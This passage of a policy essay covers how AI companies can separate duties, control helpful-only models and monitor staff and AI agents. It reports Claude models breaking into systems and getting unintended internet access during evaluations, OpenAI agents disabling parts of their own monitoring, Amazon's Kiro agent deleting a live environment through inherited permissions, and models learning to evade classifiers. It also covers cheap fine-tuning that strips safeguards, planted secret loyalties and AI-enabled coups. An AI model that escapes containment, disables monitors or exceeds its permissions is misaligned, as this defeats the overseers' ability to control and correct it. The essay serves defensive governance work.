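| Ordinary staff | Everyone not named below | Use models with the normal safeguards | No helpful-only access |
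| Testers | Named capability testers and red-teamers | Question a helpful-only model through a logged tool | One project, 90 days |
| Data builders | Named staff who train classifiers | Run large automated jobs on it | Outputs stay in restricted storage, 90 days |
| Model builders | A handful of engineers | Fine-tune it or copy its files | Isolated machines, 30 days |

Rank doesn't appear in the table. An executive who doesn't test models has no more need for a helpful-only one than a receptionist does.

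The tiers offer little protection if everybody can fine-tune the ordinary model. Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 to make GPT-3.5 Turbo give the most harmful kind of answer to 88.8% of their requests. Anyone with a similar tool can make something close to a helpful-only model within a few hours. The company therefore has to control permission to fine-tune as well, and automatically move any model that fails its safety test into the restricted tiers. Models descended from a helpful-only model should start in those tiers, whatever their new purpose.

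Tiers can't control what a tester asks, so monitoring is needed for that. Stix and colleagues also point out that confining a model to a small group can reduce accountability, because fewer people know what it can do or how the group uses it. Someone outside the group should be able to read its logs.

### Expiry and release

Each fine-tune needs an expiry date, after which the company's machines will not load it. A team that still wants to use it has to retest it with the current tests, which may include questions nobody had thought of when the model was new. The company should keep the record and a locked copy of any model that people outside the team used, because they may be needed as evidence if a problem comes to light later. A model's expiry does not apply to models derived from it, so the register should alert the owners of those models when the original expires or fails a test.

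Only an entry in the register can authorize a model's release. Before loading a model, a machine computes the file's fingerprint and looks for a matching entry that is unexpired and approved for the intended audience. If there isn't one, the model doesn't run. The company can check this every day by trying to load a harmless unregistered model, which should never start.

This would stop an engineer from quietly connecting Clinic to a public website, at least on the company's own servers. It wouldn't stop someone who had copied the file to a rented machine, or who could edit the register. It also can't stop a model that passed every test but has a hidden loyalty.

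If somebody later suspects such a loyalty, the register narrows the search. For example, if a departing engineer claims to have planted one, the company can list every model and dataset the engineer touched, withdraw those models and all their descendants, and rebuild them from a parent that predates the engineer's recorded work, using data that somebody else selected. The rebuilt models may still carry the loyalty if the engineer's data influenced that parent before the company kept records.

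## Separating the powers to write, approve and release

A register of approved models protects the public only if the engineer who wants to release a model can't also mark it as approved. The same is true of approved prompts and exemptions. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. Banks relied on it long before they had computers, and most of the ideas an AI company needs to apply it date from the 1970s and 1980s.

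### From two keys to two people

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the point to Roger Needham and gave bank deposit boxes and nuclear weapons as examples. If different people hold the keys, one person's mistake or dishonesty can't open the lock. Another principle, least privilege, gives each person and program only the access their work requires, so investigators have fewer places to look when someone misuses a permission.

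Requiring two permissions for an action adds no protection if one person holds both. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that computer security had taken its ideas from the military, which mainly wants to keep secrets, whereas a business mainly wants to prevent fraud and error in its records. Their model borrowed two rules from bookkeeping. Staff may change important data only through approved procedures, and no one may carry out every step of a transaction. If one clerk orders goods, another records their arrival and a third authorises payment, a dishonest clerk acting alone cannot make the business pay for goods that never arrived.

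Their model also bars anyone who can certify a procedure as sound from running it on live data, because that person could approve a payment program with a hidden flaw and then exploit the flaw. An AI company runs an equivalent risk when an engineer who maintains the release software also uses it to release prompts.

The paper prompted a workshop that October, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes it. The workshop's sponsors included part of the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called.

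Permanent roles can be too rigid for a small team. Nash and Poland, of the British company Gamma Secure Systems, described a commercial policy in which what a person may do depends on what they have already done. Under such a policy, an engineer could write one prompt change and approve a colleague's, but could never approve their own. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that separated duties sensibly but failed the rules of Clark and Wilson's 1987 model, so a company needn't follow that model exactly.

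NIST's current version is control AC-5, which requires an organisation to document which duties need separating and set access permissions to match. NIST adds that the people who administer access shouldn't also administer audits, and that conflicts can span several systems. For example, an engineer who can't approve a prompt change may still be able to set a flag that loads a different prompt.

Dual authorisation, the optional addition to CM-5, is stricter because even a single action needs two people. NIST expects both to have the skill to judge whether the change matches the approved version, and makes both accountable. It also suggests rotating the job among staff, which makes collusion harder.

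### Who should hold which power

Making a change involves at least three powers: writing it, approving it and releasing it. Three other powers can undermine these. Someone who grants exemptions can let a change skip review, someone who controls the logs can hide what happened, and someone who sets permissions can give themselves any of the other powers.

| Power | What the holder can do | Who might hold it | What the same person must not do |
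|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Draft a change to a prompt, flag or model | Product engineers and researchers | Approve, release or exempt the same change |
| Approve | Accept a change or send it back | Policy staff and engineers from other teams | Write the same change |
| Release | Put an approved change in front of users | On-call engineers, using the release software | Write the same change |
| Grant exemptions | Free a person, account or route from a safeguard | Two or three safeguards staff | Exempt themselves or their own work |
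| Read the logs | Look for misuse by staff | A monitoring team outside the product division | Hold any other power in this table |
| Change permissions | Decide who holds the other five powers | Security administrators, acting in pairs | Hold any other power in this table |

The first four restrictions apply to one change at a time, so a product engineer can still approve another team's work. The last two are permanent. Engineers will need to read some logs to fix faults, but they shouldn't check the logs for misuse. No one should be able to delete logs without a second person's approval. An older version of a NIST control, reproduced in Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records.

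An approver may also release the change, since the writer is still a different person. In that case the software has to prevent anyone from altering the text between approval and release.

The power to change permissions is the easiest to overlook. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, finding out whether a user called O'Hara can ever read a file means checking whether O'Hara has access now, can change who has access, can change who may make that change, and so on. At an AI company, an engineer who can't approve their own prompt might be able to add a friend to the list of approvers, or open a second account and approve it from there. The release software should therefore check that two approvals come from two people, not just two accounts. Any edit to the list of approvers should also need two people.

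An assessor can use the same questions to test whether a company has separated these duties. The assessor starts with one ordinary engineer and lists everything that person can change, then everything those changes would let them do. If the engineer could end up putting a new prompt live alone, the company hasn't separated the duties, even if its policy document says it has.

A start-up with five engineers can't give each of six powers to a different person, but it can have a second engineer approve every change and give control of the permissions to someone outside the engineering team. It can also copy its logs to a service where no engineer can delete them.

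### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a company makes 400 changes a month to its prompts, flags and models, and four of them break the usage policy. Each reviewer catches 70% of the violations they see, but 5% of all changes go live through emergency access, without review. If violations are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed changes, then on average 0.2 violations a month skip review and reviewers see the other 3.8.

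One reviewer misses 30% of the 3.8 violations, or 1.14, so a total of 1.34 a month reach users. If a second reviewer works independently, a violation gets through only when both miss it. The chance of that is 30% of 30%, or 9%, which lowers the total to 0.54.

| Arrangement | Missed in review | Through emergency access | Total a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 3.80 | 0.20 | 4.00 |
| One reviewer | 1.14 | 0.20 | 1.34 |
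| Two independent reviewers | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Two reviewers, one of whom copies half the time | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Two reviewers with the same blind spots | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Three independent reviewers | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Reviewers are rarely this independent. The second is often busy and sees that a respected colleague has already approved the change. Suppose the second reviewer repeats the first one's verdict half the time and reviews properly the other half. The chance that both miss a violation rises from 9% to 19.5%, and 0.94 violations a month get through, which halves the benefit of having a second reviewer. If the second reviewer always copies the first, the benefit disappears, although the company's records still show two approvals for every change.

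Honest reviewers who never see each other's verdicts can also miss the same things. Suppose half of the violations are obvious and each reviewer catches 95% of them, while the other half are subtle and each reviewer catches 45%. Each reviewer still catches 70% overall, but the two now tend to miss the same subtle violations, and 0.78 violations get through. For instance, two engineers from the same team may both fail to notice that a prompt breaks a rule on medical advice because neither has read the rule.

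The software can reduce copying by hiding each reviewer's verdict until both have submitted one. Choosing reviewers with different knowledge helps reduce shared blind spots, so one might come from the policy team and the other from engineering.

A company can also measure how independent its reviewers are by slipping 20 known violations a year into the queue, with a block that stops them from going live. If two reviewers work independently and each catches 70%, about two of the 20 should get past both. If five or six get past both, the reviewers are probably copying each other or sharing a blind spot. With only 20 tests, a count slightly above two could be luck.

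### Emergency access

In the two-reviewer example, more than a third of the violations that reach users come through emergency access, even though only 5% of changes use it. A third reviewer would read the other 380 changes a month and stop another 0.24 violations, but none of those that come through emergency access. If two reviewers instead checked the 20 emergency changes the next morning, they would find 0.18 violations in 40 reviews. That is about seven times as many violations per review, though users would have been exposed to them overnight.

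Emergency changes are probably riskier than average, since tired people write them quickly. If 3% of them broke the policy and the total stayed at four a month, emergency access would account for about two thirds of the violations that got through. These averages don't describe a malicious employee, who would choose the route without review.

Staff still need a way to make emergency changes without two approvals. If a chatbot starts telling people to mix dangerous chemicals at 3 a.m., they shouldn't have to wait for two approvers to wake up. In its advice on dual authorisation, NIST tells organisations to consider the risk when public safety needs an immediate response. It also describes an "audited override", which lets people in named roles bypass access controls under conditions set in advance, such as a threat to human life, and tells organisations to disable emergency accounts automatically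 after a fixed period.

An on-call engineer at an AI company can handle most emergencies by restoring the last approved version, turning a safeguard back on, or taking the product offline. The engineer should be able to do any of these immediately and alone. These actions can also cause harm, since taking a product offline interrupts everyone who relies on it, but the company has already reviewed any version or safeguard the engineer restores.

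New text and looser safeguards need more care, and the software can handle them in five steps:

1. The engineer writes a sentence explaining the emergency.
2. The software opens the permission for four hours and alerts a second person, who can cancel it.
3. It records every change and keeps all logging on.
4. After 24 hours, it removes the change unless two reviewers have approved it.
5. Someone outside the engineer's team reads the whole record that week.

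The first step is what Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls a "prescript", a rule that someone has to follow before getting access. Although it looks like a formality, it creates a moment for human judgement and discourages abuse. An engineer who has to type "I want to fix the tone before the demo" may realise that this isn't an emergency.

A good motive alone doesn't justify using the emergency route. The employee who edited Grok's prompt in February 2025 also thought the new line would help.

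### Executives who can overrule an approver

The reviewer calculation assumes that someone who notices a violation will stop it. But an approver might notice one and sign anyway, because the person who wants the change sets their pay. Suppose executives back one violation in ten, and no reviewer dares to block those. With two independent reviewers, the number of violations getting through rises from 0.54 to 0.89 a month. More reviewers wouldn't help if they all answered to the same executive.

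Executives sometimes have good reasons to overrule an approver, who may be too cautious or may have misread the policy. To keep these overrides visible, a company can require the executive to record the reason under their own name and have the software send it to a committee of the board of directors. For a short list of safeguards, such as those on biological weapons, the committee must approve the override first.

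The executive should also have no deployment permission. An executive who wants to change a prompt then has to persuade at least two other people, each of whom can refuse or warn the board. This will inconvenience founders who like to edit the product themselves, but most chief executives already need a second signature to pay a supplier.

Dismissal is harder to guard against, because an executive who can replace an approver with someone more compliant doesn't need to overrule them. The company can require the committee's consent before anyone dismisses, demotes or reassigns an approver. This protects approvers only to the extent that the committee is independent of the executive, which it may not be in a company controlled by one person.

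An adviser has even less power than an approver. Before OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in 2024, its Safety Advisory Group received a scorecard of risks and advised the company's leaders, according to the Sun Journal. The leaders could presumably have ignored the advice. But an OpenAI representative said that they had agreed in April to a "fallback plan" to launch an earlier version, which the company had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. A plan like this makes it easier to reject the newer version, because nobody has to cancel the launch.

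### The joint safety board

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, and had reviewed models including GPT-4.

The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Windows Central, that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the model's release without the safety board's approval. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI's board of directors hadn't heard about the test. One independent director learned of it from an employee after a board meeting that chief executive Sam Altman had attended.

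Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had encountered Microsoft's chatbot months before its troubled launch in the Bing search engine. Microsoft told Semafor that its chat tests in India had begun in late 2020 with "earlier models". GPT-4 didn't exist then, so the tests can't have started with it, but the statement doesn't rule out that Microsoft added GPT-4 to the same programme later.

If the Journal's account is right, the safety board could reject a release but couldn't stop a company from releasing the model without asking. Microsoft had a working copy of the model and could offer it to users itself. A technical control would have had to prevent Microsoft's servers from running GPT-4 for the public without a signed approval from the board, which neither company could issue alone.

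The second case comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book by the Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders' accounts. It reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned the safety board had approved only one.

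Toner and three other directors removed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. According to Silicon UK, she later said he had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions". Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying he could always offer an "innocuous-sounding explanation" when concerns arose.

According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that an independent review had found the directors' decision wasn't based on concerns about product safety or security. That challenges one explanation for the firing but doesn't establish how many enhancements the safety board had approved. The public accounts come largely from people on one side of a bitter dispute and don't show whether Altman misled the directors or was himself misinformed.

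In either case, the remedy is to let directors open the approval record themselves, so they don't have to rely on the chief executive's summary of it. With that access, Toner could have checked all three enhancements during the meeting.

### Forethought's proposals

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines the most extreme version of the problem, in which a company executive, head of state or military official uses advanced AI to seize power. The paper starts from the observation that even dictators need other people to carry out their orders. If AI systems replaced those people and obeyed one leader, nobody would be left to refuse them.

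Separation of duties also depends on the possibility that someone will refuse. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a leading AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers successfully argue that these would reduce productivity. The system will therefore follow unethical orders if they are legal, which could include an order to plant a secret loyalty in the next generation of models.

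Forethought makes six main recommendations to AI developers. The table sets each against what an executive could do about it.

| Proposal | How it could restrain an executive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write rules that stop AI from helping with coups, evading security or planting loyalties | The AI refuses to do part of the work | Staff can train refusals away, and executives may control the rules |
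| Have several independent groups test whether models follow the rules | Outsiders may notice a model that breaks them | They test only the models they receive |
| Audit models, training data and code for secret loyalties | An audit may expose a planted loyalty | Questioning a finished model can miss one |
| Build security that holds even against senior executives | An executive can't reach unguarded models alone | Executives usually hire and pay the security staff |
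| Share information on capabilities, rules and the use of computing power | Outsiders may spot an unusual project | The company writes the disclosures |
| Give several outside parties access to the same capabilities | No small group has powerful AI to itself | More people are able to misuse it |

Forethought also wants governments to require these measures through purchasing contracts, regulation and legislation, and to hire enough technical staff to oversee the companies. It recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

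Forethought accepts that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup could first remove many of the safeguards. But it argues that one person can't remove government oversight or contract terms that software enforces. Other measures will be harder to remove if they work efficiently and people accept the reasons for them. A leader who never sees a clear opportunity for a coup may also never plan one.

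The first answer is the most convincing, because it puts the second key outside the company. As Forethought recognises, a government could itself become the threat, so it would be safer for several institutions to hold keys. The answer about efficiency is weaker. An executive has less reason to remove a smooth procedure for convenience, but just as much reason to remove it if it blocks something they badly want. The third answer is plausible but almost impossible to test.

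Most of these measures would be excessive if the only concern were a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the dangers it described required AI much more advanced than existed then. But security that executives can't bypass is useful now, and the first steps take little work. Companies can remove executives' deployment permissions and have someone outside their chain of command control the list of approvers. Companies should also require approvals from different people, because if an executive tells one AI agent to write a change and another to approve it, only one person has made the decision.

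### The cost in speed

Two reviews of each of the 380 ordinary changes, at 20 minutes a review, would take about 253 hours a month, or more than one and a half full-time jobs. Reviewers will also reject some harmless changes. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 2%, about 15 harmless changes a month will need another round of review. Some of those will be safety fixes, and users will keep getting bad answers until the fixes are released.

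AI could make the queue much longer by letting engineers write changes faster. If the invented company's changes increased tenfold while its reviewers' hours stayed the same, each review would have to shrink from 20 minutes to two. Changes to prompts and flags may not increase that much, because much of the code engineers write with AI never affects how a model treats its users. But a company that planned its review team before its engineers used AI should check whether the team is still big enough.

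*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. If the number of accepted changes also doubled, the firm still reversed about twice as many changes as before. Reversals are a poor measure of policy violations, because a firm reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem and cares about it.

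In the earlier example, a doubling would mean 800 changes and eight violations a month. If two independent reviewers still caught 70% each, 1.08 violations would get through, twice as many as before. If the extra work made them hurry and each caught only 50%, 2.3 would get through, more than with one careful reviewer and the original 400 changes.

The company can save time by reserving the second reviewer for risky changes. Suppose 60 of the original 400 changes touch a safeguard or a sensitive topic, and these include three of the four violations. Giving those 60 two reviewers and the rest one takes 437 reviews a month and lets through 0.74 violations, compared with 760 reviews and 0.54 violations if every change gets two reviewers. Compared with one reviewer for everything, it adds 57 reviews and gains three quarters of the benefit of a full second review. The software should sort the changes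 by what they touch, because an author in a hurry will be tempted to label a risky change as routine.

An AI model can also read every change first and flag possible violations, which would give human reviewers more time for difficult changes. It shouldn't count as one of the two approvers, particularly if the same model wrote the change, since it may overlook the same problems again.

The company should also track how long people wait for review. When ordinary review takes a week, engineers start using emergency access for changes that aren't emergencies. In the original example, if delays pushed the share of changes using emergency access from 5% to 27%, two independent reviewers would let through as many violations as one reviewer did before.

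## Monitoring staff and the AI agents that act for them

A person with legitimate access can misuse a model without changing anything. Two approvers can stop a bad change to a prompt, but nobody approves the questions a tester types into a helpful-only model, so the only trace of misuse may be in the logs. Staff are also handing more of their work to AI agents, which can act with an engineer's permissions faster than any colleague could check their actions.

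### What to record

Misuse and legitimate testing can look the same in a transcript, so the log has to include enough context for a reader to compare what the person did with what they were supposed to do.

| What the log records | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The person, and any agent acting for them | Whether a human or an agent took the action |
| The model and the route | Use of a helpful-only model for work that doesn't need one |
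| The safeguards running at the time | An exemption that nobody requested |
| The project that justified the access | Questions unrelated to that project |
| Prompts, answers and classifier scores | Requests that the public model would refuse |
| Commands the agent ran and files it opened | Damage that the conversation doesn't mention |
| Copies of the answers | Dangerous material leaving restricted storage |

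Suppose a tester has an approved plan to ask a helpful-only model 400 questions about viruses, and the log contains 460. Most of the extra 60 are rewordings, which is normal because testers improvise. But nine are about buying laboratory equipment without attracting attention, and the tester copied those answers to a personal drive. The reviewer can now ask the tester about those nine questions, though they don't prove misuse. With only the transcripts, the reviewer would have 460 alarming questions and no reason to pick out those nine.

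### Who keeps the logs

The monitoring team in the earlier table of roles sits outside the product division and holds none of the other powers. It should also control where the logs are stored, because anyone who can edit the record of their own work can hide both mistakes and crimes. An engineer might also turn logging off for an innocent reason, such as speeding up a slow service. The empty log then looks the same as one from a week when nothing happened, which is roughly how the gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms lasted so long.

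The model servers should send a record of each request straight to storage that accepts new entries but no edits. Every hour, software should compare the number of requests the servers answered with the number of records that arrived. If the servers answered 50,000 requests and only 46,000 records arrived, somebody has to find the 4,000 missing records, even if nothing in the log looks suspicious.

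No single administrator should be able to lock everyone else out. Pistillo and colleagues include the case of Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, in their collection of insider cases. Childs had legitimate administrative access to the city's network and denied the city control over parts of it. A company with only one log administrator could be locked out of its logs in the same way.

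The monitoring team needs watching too, since its members can read dangerous answers and their colleagues' private questions. The system should record every search by the team, and someone outside the team should read a sample. The software should send alerts about an executive or the head of monitoring to a board committee.

### Reviewing afterwards or blocking in real time

Offline monitoring examines records of actions after they happen, while real-time blocking checks each action first and can stop it. Offline review is cheaper and doesn't interrupt anyone, but it can't undo a deletion or recall a message already sent outside the organization.

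Before it disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into real computer systems, Anthropic relied mainly on offline review for its evaluations. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Thezvi says models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and points out that Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review.

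Only three of those cases involved break-ins. If each break-in appeared in one transcript, a random 1% sample would have had about a 3% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about a 27% chance. Sampling is much better at finding faults that show up everywhere. A reviewer looking for open internet connections might have found this one in a few dozen transcripts.

Anthropic has since built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

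Blocking every suspicious action would interrupt a lot of legitimate work, though. Suppose a company's staff and agents take a million actions a day, one of them harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. If it blocks whatever it flags, it will interrupt about 1,000 legitimate tasks a day. If people review the flags afterwards instead, at five minutes each, the work will take about 83 hours a day and require about ten full-time reviewers.

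The company can limit blocking to actions that could delete data, copy a model or weaken a safeguard. If these are 1% of all actions, the monitor will wrongly block about ten a day. For everything else, a slower and more careful model can review the flags before people do. If it dismisses 98% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the correct ones, people will have about 20 flags a day to read, but the share of harmful actions caught will fall from 90% to 85.5%.

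Offline review also avoids tipping anyone off. A person whose request is blocked learns at once where the limit is and can try different wording. Models can learn to do this too. When Anthropic put a similar classifier into its training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. Offline review is also better at spotting a pattern spread over weeks of short conversations, none of which would justify a block on its own.

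### What Anthropic and OpenAI monitor

Anthropic was already monitoring its internal coding agents offline in April 2026, and in August it reported extending this to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". That is a large expansion, but it covers only agents running the most capable models. It does not seem to cover an employee who types a question about a virus into a helpful-only model's chat window. The planned controls against accidentally running agents with weaker protections do not seem to cover this case either, although another control may.

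Anthropic has also set a goal of keeping central logs of all its critical development work. Someone reading those logs could connect the steps of an engineer who fine-tunes a model, exempts an account and publishes a bot. But central logs are more valuable to a thief and expose more about each member of staff.

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) describes a monitoring system with several layers. The lowest layer uses activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. The next layers are a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. Presumably the checks that need little compute cover most of the traffic, and those that need more cover only what looks suspicious, as in the example with two monitors. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents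 and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic.

In an outside examination, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in an earlier version of the monitoring, as it stood in July.

Both companies built these systems mainly to catch misaligned AI, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. A monitor designed for that purpose could miss misuse by staff. If an engineer tells an agent to turn off a classifier and it does, the agent has followed its instructions, so the monitor may have no reason to flag it. The company needs the monitor to check both whether the agent followed its instructions and whether the person had the authority to give them. The logs already contain most of what the second check needs, so adding it should take much less work than building a separate system.

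### How an agent makes a change that nobody approved

When an engineer starts a coding agent on a computer where they are already logged in, the agent works through that login. If the agent changes a setting, the release software checks the login, finds an engineer with the right permission and accepts the change, even if the engineer is away from the computer. If the engineer's account can skip review, so can the agent. And if the agent can propose a change under its own name and approve it under the engineer's, one person and their software may satisfy a rule requiring two approvals.

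The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused a 13-hour disruption the previous December at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing division. According to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026), the disruption affected a system in mainland China after Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. Kiro normally needed two people's approval before it deployed a change. But it had inherited elevated permissions from its operator, and a configuration error gave it broader access than intended.

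The Decoder notes that the newspaper's account came from four people familiar with the matter. The affected system handled AWS's cost management features. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervening and that there had been at least two such outages.

Amazon rejected this description. It told CRN that the event was brief and resulted from "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). A spokesperson also said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action, and that users decide which actions it can take (PYMNTS, *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*). In a statement printed in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), Amazon argued that misconfigured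 access can cause trouble with any developer tool, called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false", and listed mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems among its additional safeguards.

The two sides disagree more about who was to blame than about what went wrong. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand. But an engineer would probably have paused before deleting a live system, and the two approvals were meant to ensure a similar pause when an agent was doing the work. Either way, someone had more access than they should have. If Amazon added the peer review rule because of this incident, then before the rule one person could probably get access to the live system without a colleague's agreement. The detail about inherited permissions still comes from unnamed employees.

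The argument continued in March, when Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document had originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that somebody deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it. The company could have been hiding an embarrassing finding or correcting a mistaken one.

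Although an outage isn't a breach of a usage policy, an agent that can delete a live environment by using a staff member's access could turn off a blocking classifier in the same way.

Inherited access can also spread from one agent to another, as in the earlier case of the deleted jobs at Anthropic. Section 5.2.5 of Anthropic's August risk report covers this kind of failure, which thezvi lists as "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". The employee who set the task probably did not know how many agents were working on it or what they could do.

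### Giving agents their own accounts

Each agent should have its own account, linked to the person who started it. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make a chatbot respond faster. The agent finds that a blocking classifier adds half a second to every answer, and that a configuration flag would turn it off.

| Stage | Agent using the engineer's login | Agent with its own account |
|---|---|---|
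| Finding the flag | Can read and change it | Can only read it |
| Turning off the classifier | The change goes live | The software refuses and opens a request |
| Approval | The engineer's permission is enough | Someone from the safeguards team decides |
| Log entry | Names only the engineer | Names the agent and the engineer |
| Stopping the agent | The company locks the engineer out too | The company closes one account |

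An agent's account should have only the permissions its task requires, and those permissions should end when the task does. An agent that starts other agents shouldn't be able to give them more access than it has. Anthropic has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, which follows the same principle.

Someone other than the person who started the agent must approve any change to a safeguard. Safeguards include the monitoring itself because Rao (2026), in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, reported that OpenAI's agents had disabled parts of the system that monitors them.

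Human approval works better when it's rare enough for the approver to pay attention. By default, Kiro requires approval for everything an agent does, but an engineer who gets 200 requests a day will soon approve them without reading, or change the setting so that they stop. Anthropic uses software to control much of what people don't review. It confines its most autonomous agents to isolated environments or checks their actions with classifiers, and it runs an automated review of changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. These checks can cover far more changes than people could, but a change to a safeguard still needs a second person.

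An engineer in a hurry may still paste their own password into the agent's instructions. For the most sensitive changes, the company can also require a physical security key that someone has to touch, so that the password alone isn't enough. An engineer who wants the classifier off could also edit the flag directly, without the agent, so the ordinary review of configuration changes has to cover those edits too.

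When an agent goes wrong, someone has to be able to stop it quickly. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that American government agencies treat AI models with privileged access as insiders, monitor them continuously and decide beforehand which behaviour disqualifies a model from access. If a model behaves that way, the agency would contain it, revoke its authority and hold a formal review. An AI company could adopt the same procedure for its own agents. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a November 2026 announcement of Control Room, which the company describes as a way to "track and stop AI workloads". The person on call will hesitate less to use such a tool if stopping an agent doesn't also interrupt the engineer's own work.

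### Privacy and reporting wrongdoing

Most people whose conversations are logged will have done nothing wrong. Employees ask their company's chatbot about medical symptoms, debts and difficult managers. Even an accurate monitor will wrongly flag some innocent employees. Suppose three people in a company of 3,000 are misusing a model. A monitor that catches all three and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 33 people, 30 of them innocent. If the company treated a flag as proof, it would discipline about ten innocent people for every guilty one, so a flag is only a reason to read further.

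Monitoring can be heavier where access is more dangerous. Before people get access to a helpful-only model, they should agree that someone will regularly read their transcripts. For staff using the public model with its normal safeguards, the company can keep transcripts closed unless a classifier raises a flag and two people agree that there is a reason to look.

Deleting old transcripts protects privacy too, but it can destroy evidence. Anthropic's search of its feedback platforms covered eleven months. If the company had deleted everything after 90 days, it could have checked only about the last three months. Keeping transcripts longer on exempt routes than on ordinary ones would be a reasonable compromise.

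Monitoring can also discourage people from reporting wrongdoing. An employee who thinks the company is hiding a safety problem might use the company's chatbot to organise their evidence or draft a complaint. If managers can search the logs, they can identify the employee before they file the complaint. The person running the search may see little difference between looking for someone leaking secrets and looking for a critic.

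A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell these apart. On 1 October 2026 the company said it had parted with three employees who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, worked on safety and replied a week later with a public letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI.

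In the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time and hadn't been the source of a press leak. They argued that if normal conduct could suddenly become grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives more of both accounts. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations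 of "clear policies", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't say more specifically what the three had done.

Either account could be true on the public evidence. Someone who cares about safety can still share something they shouldn't, and a company can enforce a genuine rule in a way that frightens people who haven't broken any. The dispute is about sharing information, not what the researchers asked a model, so it isn't evidence that monitoring model use caused the dismissals. It shows that safety staff and their employer can disagree about what the rules allowed, even when the employer thinks the rules are clear.

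A company can avoid some of this uncertainty by writing down, when it brings in an outside evaluator, which staff may talk to the evaluator, what they may share and who decides doubtful cases. If OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on such a list, an investigator could have compared it with what each of them sent. A company should also require someone outside an employee's chain of management to approve any search of that employee's records, and log the reason for the search.

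Staff also need a way to contact the board or an outside authority without being monitored by the company. A dishonest employee could use this channel to leak secrets. Limiting it to short text messages would prevent leaks of model weights, which are far too large to send this way, but not of a valuable research idea that fits in a paragraph. The company would be accepting some risk of leaks in return for hearing about problems that don't appear in its logs. An employee told the independent director about Microsoft's reported GPT-4 test in India, and might never have done so if they had expected managers to read the message.

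## Showing regulators and auditors that the controls work

California requires large AI companies to explain how they manage the risks of using their own models, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Both laws, like the European Union's code of practice, deal mainly with catastrophic risks, so they are more likely to cover a missing filter for biological threats than a prompt edit that spreads a political falsehood. None of the three guarantees that an outsider will test the controls.

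### What California and New York require

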